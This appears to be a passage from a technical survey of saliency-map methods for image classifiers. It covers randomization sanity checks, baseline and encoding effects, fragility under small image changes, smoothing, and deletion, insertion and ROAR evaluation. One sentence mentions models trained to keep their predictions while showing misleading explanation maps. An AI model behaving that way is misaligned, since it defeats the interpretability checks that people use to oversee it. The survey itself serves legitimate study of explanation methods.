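Adebayo's group give half this amount because an extra $\alpha$ in their integral turns $w$ into $w/2$. The scores for the three-pixel classifier $3x_1 + x_2 - x_3$ and the image $(1, 0, 2)$ would then add up to 0.5 instead of 1, which violates completeness. The error doesn't affect their argument, since halving every score changes neither the order of the pixels nor the rescaled picture.

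The first dispute about these tests was over integrated gradients. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that networks with random weights gave explanations visually and numerically similar to those of trained networks. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that the numerical similarity came from two choices in the analysis.

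One choice was to include the black pixels in the rank correlation. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline these pixels get a score of 0 from any network, which raises the correlation. Two maps of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their pixels are zero. The other choice was to ignore the signs of the scores. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives maps with a correlation of 0.42, so the remaining correlation did not come from the network's weights. When they also kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.

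They also printed the sum of the scores under each map. This sum approached 0 as the weights became random, a change that the rescaled heat maps hid. Their reply covers one method on one set of digits, and they don't claim it proves that the maps are trustworthy. The full paper by Adebayo's group reports correlations with and without signs, and the signed ones also drop sharply. So integrated gradients does depend on the weights, but a reader who sees only absolute values will miss most of that dependence.

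### Why guided backpropagation redraws the input

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that, in a network with one convolutional layer and random weights, the guided backpropagation map approaches a copy of the input image as the number of filters grows, regardless of the class. In the same network, the plain gradient approaches random noise, which is the correct result for a network that has learned nothing.

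The proof depends on which units are active. A filter's unit is active only if the filter resembles the patch of image in front of it, so the filters of the active units all lean towards that patch. In other directions their differences cancel out. For random filters $w$ with standard deviation $c$ and a patch $y$, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, w \cdot \mathbf{1}[w^\top y > 0] \,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \, \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

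which is the patch itself at a different brightness.

For example, suppose a patch has two pixels with values $(1, 0)$ and the filters are $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Each filter feeds two units, one that raises the class score by the filter's activation and one that lowers it by the same amount. Only the first two filters respond to the patch. The gradient adds each active filter once and subtracts it once, so the total is $(0, 0)$, which is correct because the score never changes. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, so it only adds $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ and gets $(2, 0)$, a brighter copy of the patch.

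Small filters are essential, because a few random filters are enough to reproduce a small patch. In one comparison, a convolutional network with 64 filters redrew an image of a cat better than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units. Nie and colleagues also show that the deconvnet produces noise in the simplest network but starts to redraw the image once the network has a max-pooling layer.

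Trained networks don't meet the assumptions of the proof, so for them the argument is approximate and relies on experiments. Trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges, and guided backpropagation redraws only the others. The researchers call this partial image recovery. They computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. In a trained VGG-16, the two gradient maps differed much more than the two guided backpropagation maps. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

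When they loaded trained weights into a random network from the first layer upwards, the guided backpropagation map kept changing until most of the convolutional layers were trained. After that it stayed almost the same, whether the fully connected layers at the end were trained or random. Randomizing only the first layer made the map blurry, which conflicts with the finding by Adebayo's group that no layer mattered. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) traced the conflict to a bug in the code of Adebayo's group, which had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomized. The X-ray comparison randomized those layers too, so it may overstate the resemblance. The main criticism still holds, because Sixt's group also found that randomizing the last layer left the guided backpropagation map unchanged. Guided backpropagation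 depends on the convolutional layers, especially the early ones that detect edges and textures, and hardly at all on the last layers, which determine the class.

### Maps that forget the class on the way back

Sixt's group found the same weakness in most of the other methods that replace the gradient with their own rules, including several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For example, the version that passes back only positive contributions multiplies the relevance scores at each layer by a table of non-negative numbers. Repeating this averages away the differences between starting points.

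Suppose that each layer passes 60% of a unit's relevance to the corresponding unit below and 40% to its neighbour. If all the relevance starts on the first of two units, it becomes $(0.6, 0.4)$ after one layer, $(0.52, 0.48)$ after two and $(0.504, 0.496)$ after three. If it starts on the second unit, the numbers are reversed. After ten layers the two results are practically equal, so if the first unit stood for "cat" and the second for "dog", both classes would have practically the same map. The product of the matrices that describe these steps converges to a rank-one matrix, which sends every starting vector in the same direction.

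In an experiment on VGG-16, this version of LRP gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Across 200 ImageNet photographs, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The two maps had an SSIM very close to 1 for the methods that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. Of the modified rules they tested, only DeepLIFT passed, because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other on the way back. When they removed that mixing, DeepLIFT failed as well. The basic LRP rule, which equals gradient times input in many networks, didn't converge.

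A common compromise uses the basic rule for the last layers and the positive rule for the convolutional ones. Randomizing the weights of VGG-16 did change the maps this combination produced, but mostly by making large areas brighter or dimmer while the fine detail stayed the same.

The group offer two reasons why people overlooked the problem for so long. Without a correct map to compare with, it is easy to blame the network for a strange explanation. Also, most ImageNet photographs contain a single object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right place. They concede that the problem may not affect some uses. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for instance, local features can be enough to predict the disease, and the image contains no competing features.

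### A redesigned test that both methods pass

The test is also weaker when a single object dominates the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should use the digit, and a random network may respond to it too because the image contains nothing else. The two networks' maps can then agree even if the saliency method is sensitive to the model, so the choice of task confounds the comparison.

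They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that a network with random weights would respond to. In the first, they deleted the lower half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. In the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. In the third, they split ImageNet classes into two groups and put a small picture from each side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. They trained a network to name only the picture from the first group, which it did with about 77% accuracy.

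Guided backpropagation passed the test on all three tasks. On the digits with added shapes, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the digit for one network and the shape for the other. On the paired photographs, both methods marked the espresso and left out the baboon, while a random network's maps covered both pictures. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other, and may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods at all.

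Yona and Greenfeld judged these examples by eye, without similarity scores, but the result is compatible with the theory. A network that learns to ignore baboons can do so in its convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation then has no baboon patches to redraw. They didn't compare one network's maps for two different classes, a comparison on which guided backpropagation does badly. Their experiments do refute the stronger claim that guided backpropagation's maps are independent of the model.

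### When noise gets the best score

Another group, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), objects to the way the test measures change. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* reports that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP score poorly in the weight test. Yet they beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in a test that blurs the regions a map marks and records how far the prediction falls. Several members of the group helped invent LRP, so they have a stake in the answer, but their mathematical points don't depend on that.

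The first concerns SSIM. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, the factor is about 0.8. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and so, nearly, is the factor. A method that produces meaningless speckle therefore gets the best possible score for change. Gradients are noisy to begin with, so part of their success in the test may come from the noise.

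Randomizing the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake matter, so a faithful map should stay dark there. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups of activations, equal in number, and one group is at least ten times as strong as the other. Binder and colleagues proved that the weak group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more than the strong one. In some networks, skip connections also help preserve behaviour by copying activations past a layer. When the researchers randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, which has such connections, the class scores changed so little that a faithful map should have stayed the same.

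These points explain why a good map may keep some of its structure, but they don't justify a map that is the same for a cat and a dog. The blurring test is also weak when a photograph contains one object, because a method that outlines the object will do well whether or not it reflects the choice of class. Binder's group accept that a map should respond to the model's weights, but they want researchers to use the test for this only to decide whether there is an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

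Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), two of whom were also in Binder's group, try to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their first variant reduces the influence of noise by sampling. Their second avoids similarity scores, which they describe as biased, and instead measures how much more complex a map becomes when all the weights are random. A map full of noise from the start has little room to become more complex, so its noise no longer improves its score. This variant assumes that a random network should have a disorderly map, but the one-filter example shows that edges can appear in the true gradient of an untrained network.

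### What a pass is worth

Passing a sanity check shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and printed the resulting noise would pass, even though its output would explain nothing. The plain gradient also passes, although it misses decisive evidence once the class score has saturated. It is also easy to design a method specifically to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that the outline of a handwritten 3 disappears when the network has learned from random labels. This removes a misleading feature, but it doesn't establish that the pixels left in a normally trained network's map are the ones the network used.

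Failing a randomization test is more informative than passing one, provided that the class scores changed and the images contain details that a trained network would learn to ignore. If a map stays the same when the last layers are randomized, it can't explain how those layers chose between a husky and a malamute, though it might still help show which textures the early layers respond to. The result can also depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), which tests networks that draw boxes around objects, a combination of SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation passed on one detector and failed on another.

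### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon into an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it had made many comparisons without correcting for those that would look positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025, argues that research on neural networks has the same problem on a larger scale. It collects cases in which a method gave a plausible explanation of a network with random weights. For saliency maps, it relies on the experiments of Adebayo's group. Other cases involve probes, small classifiers trained to extract a piece of information from a network's activations, and circuit discovery, the search for the part of a network responsible for a behaviour.

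The paper proposes a statistical test. One first chooses a number $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits its network. For a saliency map, $T$ could be the correlation between the scores of the regions and the effect of actually changing those regions. One then computes $T$ for the trained network and for $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\, b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}} \,\}}{B + 1}$$

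If 3 out of 100 random networks fit their maps at least as well as the trained network fits its own, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Adebayo's test measures whether the map changes, whereas this test measures whether the map fits the trained network better than other maps fit random networks. A map of pure speckle passes Adebayo's test but should fail this one, because it wouldn't predict the effects of changing the image.

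The paper's experiments, which apply the test to language models and not to saliency maps, show how much the comparison can alter a conclusion. Probes at every layer of BERT, a well-known language model, told positive from negative film reviews far better than guessing would. But no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. Its example is a system with two internal switches that both copy the input, and the output is on if either switch is on. An explanation that mentions either one of the switches alone predicts the output perfectly, but forcing each switch on or off separately shows that both matter. The classifier that needs only one of a cat's ears poses the same problem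 for a saliency map, and comparison with random networks wouldn't settle which ear the map should mark.

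## Can a map change while the prediction stays the same?

Randomization tests check whether a map stays the same when the classifier changes. Researchers have also changed the map while the classifier's prediction stayed the same, by altering how a computer encodes the image, the baseline, or a few details too faint to see. Whether this counts against the map depends on which of these they changed.

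### The constant-shift test

Pixel values in a greyscale image can run from 0 for black to 1 for white, or from −1 to 0. The choice is arbitrary as long as it matches the network. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether this choice affects the saliency map.

Suppose a classifier scores two-pixel images using weights of 3 and 1. The image $(1, 2)$ gets a score of $3 + 2 = 5$. Adding 2 to both pixels gives $(3, 4)$ and raises the weighted sum to 13. The shift adds 8 for any image, so subtracting 8 from the bias (the constant term) restores every score.

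| | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Score | 3 + 2 = 5 | 9 + 4 − 8 = 5 |
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (3, 2) | (9, 4) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | (3, 2) | (9, 4) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted with the image | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |

Kindermans's group trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and it reached 98.3% accuracy. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0, and made a second network that gave the same predictions on the shifted images by adjusting the biases in the first layer. The two networks' maps matched for the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, but not for gradient times input, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, or the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). White is 0 in the second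 encoding, so gradient times input is zero for the fully white pixels of a digit.

Integrated gradients passed with a black baseline because the value for black shifted along with the other pixel values. SmoothGrad passed only if the method it was averaging passed.

The shift can also vary from pixel to pixel. When the group added a faint checkerboard to every image and corrected the biases to match, integrated gradients failed with the black baseline too. When they used a hand-drawn cat as the shift, several methods showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. Of the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution, a relative of LRP, withstood all of these shifts. It calculates its reference point from how pixels vary across the data, so the same shift added to every image cancels out.

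### Is the test fair?

Kindermans and colleagues argue that a saliency map should not respond to input changes that don't affect the model, and they call this axiom input invariance. It goes further than the axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, which says that two networks must get the same maps if they give the same output for every input. The original and shifted two-pixel classifiers don't meet that condition, because for the input $(1, 2)$ the original computes 5 and the shifted one computes −3.

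The changed map is also calculated correctly. In the shifted encoding, an image of zeros has a score of −8, and the map's values of 9 and 4 add up to the difference between 5 and −8. But zeros there stand for a picture that would be $(-2, -2)$ in the original encoding, which is darker than black. The map changed because the baseline stayed at zero when the encoding shifted, so integrated gradients compared the image with a different picture.

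*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) makes a more general objection, that the test applies a standard suited to local sensitivity to methods designed to divide up the output. It proves that no saliency map can satisfy both completeness and a property it calls weak dependence, which requires the map to stay the same wherever the network behaves as one linear function. The two-pixel classifier, for example, is linear everywhere, so weak dependence requires the same map for every image, but completeness requires the scores to add up to a different total whenever the output differs. The paper proposes reporting the biases as well as the gradient. For the shifted classifier, this gives weights of 3 and 1 and a bias of −8, which describe the classifier fully but no longer form a single heat map.

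These replies show that integrated gradients makes no arithmetic error, but they don't help a user who never thought about how the input is encoded. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, many implementations use zero as the default baseline, and zero doesn't always represent black. The test catches a mistake that is easy to make. Kindermans's group suggest normalising the data before computing the map, which undoes this kind of shift, but they warn that it won't protect against every other transformation.

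### What a black baseline hides

Even with a fixed encoding, the choice of baseline changes the map. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) points out that integrated gradients gives more weight to values further from the baseline. A black baseline therefore gives black pixels no credit, however large their gradients. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* uses the example of a black camera, whose black pixels very likely helped the classifier recognise it.

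The consequences could be worse in medicine. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for photographs of skin because black is strongly associated with melanoma. Suppose a melanoma classifier sees one pixel of a lesion, $x_1$, and one of the surrounding skin, $x_2$, with brightness from 0 to 1, and computes

$$S = 2(1 - x_1) + 0.5\,x_2$$

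For a black lesion on light skin, $(0, 0.8)$, the score is 2.4. Integrated gradients divides it up as follows:

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Credit for the lesion | Credit for the skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Grey (0.6, 0.6) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | −0.1 |

Each row satisfies completeness. With the black baseline, healthy skin gets all the credit because the classifier already predicts melanoma for a black image. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes a baseline as an image for which the classifier's prediction is close to zero. By that definition, black is a poor baseline here and white is a better one, although a white baseline would give no credit to any white pixels that mattered. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that every baseline carries assumptions about what a missing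 feature looks like.

A black image is also unlike anything in most training sets. Integrated gradients averages the network's gradients along the path from the black image to the photograph, including those near the start, which are unconstrained because training never covered such images.

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the black baseline image, and each has drawbacks. One is to average the maps from several baselines of random noise. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) finds that this seems to make the maps more sensitive and less noisy, but points out that random noise, like a black image, is unlike anything the network was trained on. Averaging also requires a separate calculation for each noise image.

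Expected gradients uses other images from the dataset as baselines, so no colour is automatically treated as unimportant. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) demonstrates the method on an Inception network with 200 samples per map. Integrated gradients, with the same number of samples, failed to highlight black pixels. However, the user of expected gradients needs suitable data, and *Local path integration for attribution* (2023) finds that the method often overrates irrelevant background.

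A generative network can also edit the photograph into a plausible one that the classifier scores near zero. *Global Counterfactual Directions* describes MedXGAN, which does this for medical images. This approach requires training the generator together with the classifier, so the map depends on both.

Because the map depends on the baseline, users can choose a baseline that matches their question. For example, if they use a photograph of a malamute as the baseline for a photograph of a husky, the map shows which pixels account for the difference in score between the two. The map would mean little to a reader who didn't know the baseline.

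### Moving the map without changing the label

The person making the map chooses the encoding or baseline. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept those choices fixed and changed the photograph too slightly for a person to see. They computed maps with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT for 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. They then altered the photographs, changing no colour value by more than a set limit, and kept only changes that left the predicted label the same.

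Even random changes altered which pixels scored highest, though the overall shape of the maps didn't change substantially. When the group moved every value up or down by 8 levels at random, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, with each of the three methods. The top 1,000 are only about 2% of the pixels in such an image, and small fluctuations easily reorder them in a speckled map.

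Changes that the group computed specifically to alter the map were far more effective. In one photograph, they moved the focus of the map from a truck to a cloud above it, and the network correctly labelled the image "trailer truck" both before and after. The network's confidence hardly changed in these experiments. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, but its maps could still be altered.

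Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made maps match a picture chosen in advance. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its map looked like the map of a cat. In another example, the map showed text saying that the explanation had been manipulated. They tested VGG-16 with 100 randomly selected images for each of six methods, including guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution, which had passed the constant-shift test. The predicted label never changed, and the median change in the network's outputs was around a thousandth.

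Researchers have also trained models to keep their usual answers while showing misleading maps.

### Why a small step can turn the gradient

Two pixels are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose the class score is the larger of the two, which a network can compute with one ReLU:

$$S = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

For the image $(1.01, 1)$, the score is 1.01 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. For $(1, 1.01)$, the score is the same, but the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Changing each pixel by 0.01 moves all the importance from the first pixel to the second. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also switches, from $(1.01, 0)$ to $(0, 1.01)$, because the brighter pixel in each image stays brighter along the whole path from black.

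Dombrowski's group explain this geometrically. All the images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. The gradient keeps nearly the same direction along a nearly flat surface, but if the surface bends sharply, a small change to the image can turn the gradient completely. For the two-pixel score, the images that score 1.01 form two straight lines that meet at a right angle, and the two example images lie on either side of the corner.

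A network built from ReLUs has corners like this wherever a unit switches on or off. The group analysed a version in which softplus, a curve that rounds off the corner, replaces each ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the sharper the bend. They proved that between two images $p$ and $p_0$ with the same score, the direction of the gradient $n$ can change by at most

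$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature of the surface nearby, $d$ is the distance along it, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. On a crumpled surface, $d$ can be large even when the two images are almost identical. The bound limits how much the map can change in a smooth network, but a high bound doesn't prove that a network is fragile.

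Ghorbani's group add that photographs have so many pixels that tiny changes accumulate. If a unit's weights are all equal and their squares add up to 1, making the same small change to every input moves the unit's sum by about 55 times that change in an image of 3,072 values, and by 388 times in one of 150,528. The smaller images in their experiments were indeed less fragile. But in a model with only one such unit, all the derivatives would grow or shrink together, so the rescaled map would look the same. The map's pattern can change only if the change to the image affects several units differently.

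### Smoothing, and what it costs

Dombrowski's group propose computing the map from a copy of the network that uses softplus instead of ReLU, with a $\beta$ of about 1, and leaving the classifier unchanged. In the two-pixel example, the gradient becomes $(0.5025, 0.4975)$ for the first image and $(0.4975, 0.5025)$ for the second, so the maps are nearly the same. On real networks, this method recovered much of the original map from a manipulated photograph.

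For a network with a single layer, smoothing with softplus is provably equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise and infinitely many noisy copies of the image. In deeper networks, the two methods give similar-looking maps. SmoothGrad needs one run for each of its 10 to 50 noisy copies, while smoothing with softplus needs only one run in total. Both methods make the map substantially harder to manipulate, even for someone who knows about the smoothing.

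The drawback of smoothing is that the map describes a smoother function than the one that classified the image. For the image $(1.5, 1)$, the first pixel's value is enough above the second's that a small change to the second has no effect on the score. The true gradient is $(1, 0)$, but the smoothed one is about $(0.62, 0.38)$.

Training a smoother classifier avoids this mismatch. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, combined softplus with weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, and a direct penalty on curvature. They added random noise to 10,000 small photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range, and measured the correlation between the maps before and after. A value of 1 means that the map's pattern didn't change:

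| Method | Ordinary network | Smoother network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Moderate settings kept accuracy comparable, but strong weight decay reduced it sharply, and too much of either of the other two measures also lowered it. Calculating the curvature penalty exactly would take a backward pass for every input pixel, so the group estimated it from random samples. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) ignores curvature and trains the network to widen the gaps between importance scores, so that a small disturbance is less likely to change their order. Any such training produces a new network, whose maps can't explain the old network's decisions.

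Stability is not a measure of quality, since a program that printed the same picture for every photograph would score a perfect 1. The two most stable methods in the table are among those whose maps hardly depend on the class, as Sixt and colleagues found.

### An unfaithful map or a fragile network?

Ghorbani's group point out that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original photograph and the altered one, so they don't conclude that the saliency methods are broken. The maps differ because the network's sensitivities differ. In the two-pixel example, slightly raising the first pixel increases the score of $(1.01, 1)$, while slightly lowering it has no effect on the score of $(1, 1.01)$.

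A fragile gradient map can therefore be entirely faithful to the model and still be of little use. A doctor who takes a biopsy where the map is brightest assumes that the map reflects this patient's tissue. If the brightest spot would be somewhere else on an image that looks identical, the map depends on details that the doctor can't see and has no reason to care about.

In other cases, the method does cause the change. Using the same photograph and network, *SAM* (2020) ran the search for Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks from different random starting masks and compared the resulting maps. Any difference between the maps must come from the search. The maps differed less for classifiers trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the image, so the network can also influence how much the method's settings affect the map.

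Most of the evidence on fragility is about gradient methods. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) say in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that earlier work paid less attention to methods that remove parts of the image. These methods can behave differently. In the two-pixel example, blacking out the first pixel of $(1.01, 1)$ lowers the score by 0.01, and blacking out the second does nothing. The occlusion map is therefore $(0.01, 0)$, and for the other image it is $(0, 0.01)$. The two maps are nearly identical, and both correctly show that neither pixel matters much on its own. But if the software rescales each map to its own maximum, the bright spot moves from one pixel to the other, as it does with the gradient.

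### Maps from retrained networks

The same photograph can also get different maps from two networks that learned the same task. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two copies of ResNet50 on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps for the same test images. One measure was SSIM, the index of structural similarity that Adebayo's group had used. The other was the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map, given here as the approximate number of pixels in common:

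| Method | SSIM | SSIM after smoothing | Shared pixels of 500 | Shared after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 57 | 109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 78 | 140 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 99 | 136 |

Two random selections of 500 pixels would share about five, so the networks' maps overlap more than chance would predict. But even after smoothing, most of one network's top pixels weren't among the other's. Grad-CAM's high SSIM reflects the similar structure of the large blobs in its maps, but the maps' peaks fall in different places. Maps from networks with different designs overlapped even less. The gradient maps of ResNet50 and Swin-T, a vision transformer, shared about 24 of their top 500 pixels.

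The smoothing method here is SmoothGrad. With more noise, the two networks' maps became more similar to each other and less similar to their own unsmoothed versions, and Ye and Farnia prove bounds consistent with this. They argue that the right amount of smoothing depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know why a particular network made a mistake needs to see that network's own sensitivities, however unusual they are. A scientist using a classifier to learn how anaemia shows in retinal photographs needs a pattern that would reappear if the classifier were retrained.

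Maps from retrained networks can disagree even when each map is faithful to its network. Rudin argues that many different models can fit the same data equally well. If so, two accurate networks may use different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ. The overlap scores can't distinguish these differences from meaningless speckle. The scores improve after smoothing, which suggests that speckle accounts for some of the disagreement, but the rest is unexplained.

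Conclusions about regions across many images may be more stable than single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looks for shortcuts by correlating how different models rank the regions of an image. It notes that individual maps can vary with the random order of the training data and the random starting weights. Retraining with different random seeds left the main correlations highly stable for both ResNet50 and Inception v3. That supports using maps to study what a model tends to rely on across a dataset, but it doesn't make the highlighted region on any one patient's scan more reliable.

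## How can a map be tested when nobody knows the right one?

Randomization tests show whether a map depends on the classifier, and stability tests show whether it stays similar after small changes, but a map can pass both and still mark the wrong pixels. Nobody knows the correct importance scores, so researchers often check whether a map's brightest point falls inside the hand-drawn box or outline that many datasets provide for each object.

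An outline shows where the object is, not what the classifier used. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network recognised the car partly by the road, a faithful map that marks the road scores lower than a map that fills the outline of the car, which gets full marks even if the network did not use most of the car. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues treat outlines only as a proxy for the same reason. The alternative is to test the map against the classifier by changing the regions it marks and measuring how the output changes.

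### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk's group proposed two tests of this kind, similar to an earlier one in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). The deletion test removes pixels in the map's order of importance, highest first, and records the class probability as it goes. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the probability curve. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty or blurred picture in the same order, and a larger area is better.

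Suppose a map ranks four patches of an image in the order A, B, C, D. These are the probabilities as the patches disappear:

| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | Three | All four | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map's order (A, B, C, D) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Reverse order (D, C, B, A) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.625 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the first area is

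$$0.25 \times \left( \tfrac{0.9}{2} + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + \tfrac{0.1}{2} \right) = 0.30$$

The map's order does much better than its reverse. The second row also gives the insertion area, 0.625, because adding A, B, C and D to an empty picture produces that row's pictures from right to left.

That holds only if both tests fill the gaps in the same way, and Petsiuk's group filled them differently. They used a constant colour for deletion but started insertion from a blurred photograph, because sharp-edged fragments on a plain canvas can add false evidence. An oval fragment, for example, might look like a balloon.

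The deletion test can give a good map and a bad one the same score when the evidence is redundant. In the cat example, the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 if either ear is visible and 0.1 if both are covered. If the four patches are the two ears and two pieces of wallpaper, a map that ranks one ear first and the other last gets a deletion area of 0.80. A map that ranks both pieces of wallpaper above both ears gets the same area, although only the first map gives the top rank to a patch that is enough for the answer. The insertion test separates the two maps, with areas of 0.80 for the first and 0.40 for the second. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that when either of two features is enough, the deletion test treats whichever is removed first as useless.

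According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion test favours maps that pick out small regions sharply, while the insertion test favours more spread-out ones, which helps to explain why RISE does so well on insertion. Neither test reliably penalises a map for marking too much. In *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) compared a tight mask with one that also covered features the network clearly didn't use. The tight mask scored 0.981 on insertion and the larger one 0.986, and both scored 0.118 on deletion. They propose a score that subtracts a penalty for mask size, and train an explanation method to maximise it.

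Deletion and insertion are still the usual tests of faithfulness, but some methods, such as those of Gu and colleagues, now search directly for the regions that change the output most. For these methods, a high score shows that the search worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the map is right.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Deletion and insertion tests share a weakness with occlusion maps. The holes themselves can lower the class probability, because the training data contained no images with holes in them.

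In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. They removed 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random, and the accuracy of ResNet50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to name the object had survived, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen photographs with so many pixels missing.

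Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains a new network each time. ROAR computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the dataset's average colour. It then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures that network's accuracy on the altered test images. If the highest-scoring pixels were the informative ones, the new network should do badly.

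The group first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, so the worst ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all the useless features, 75% of the total, had been removed and they began removing the informative ones.

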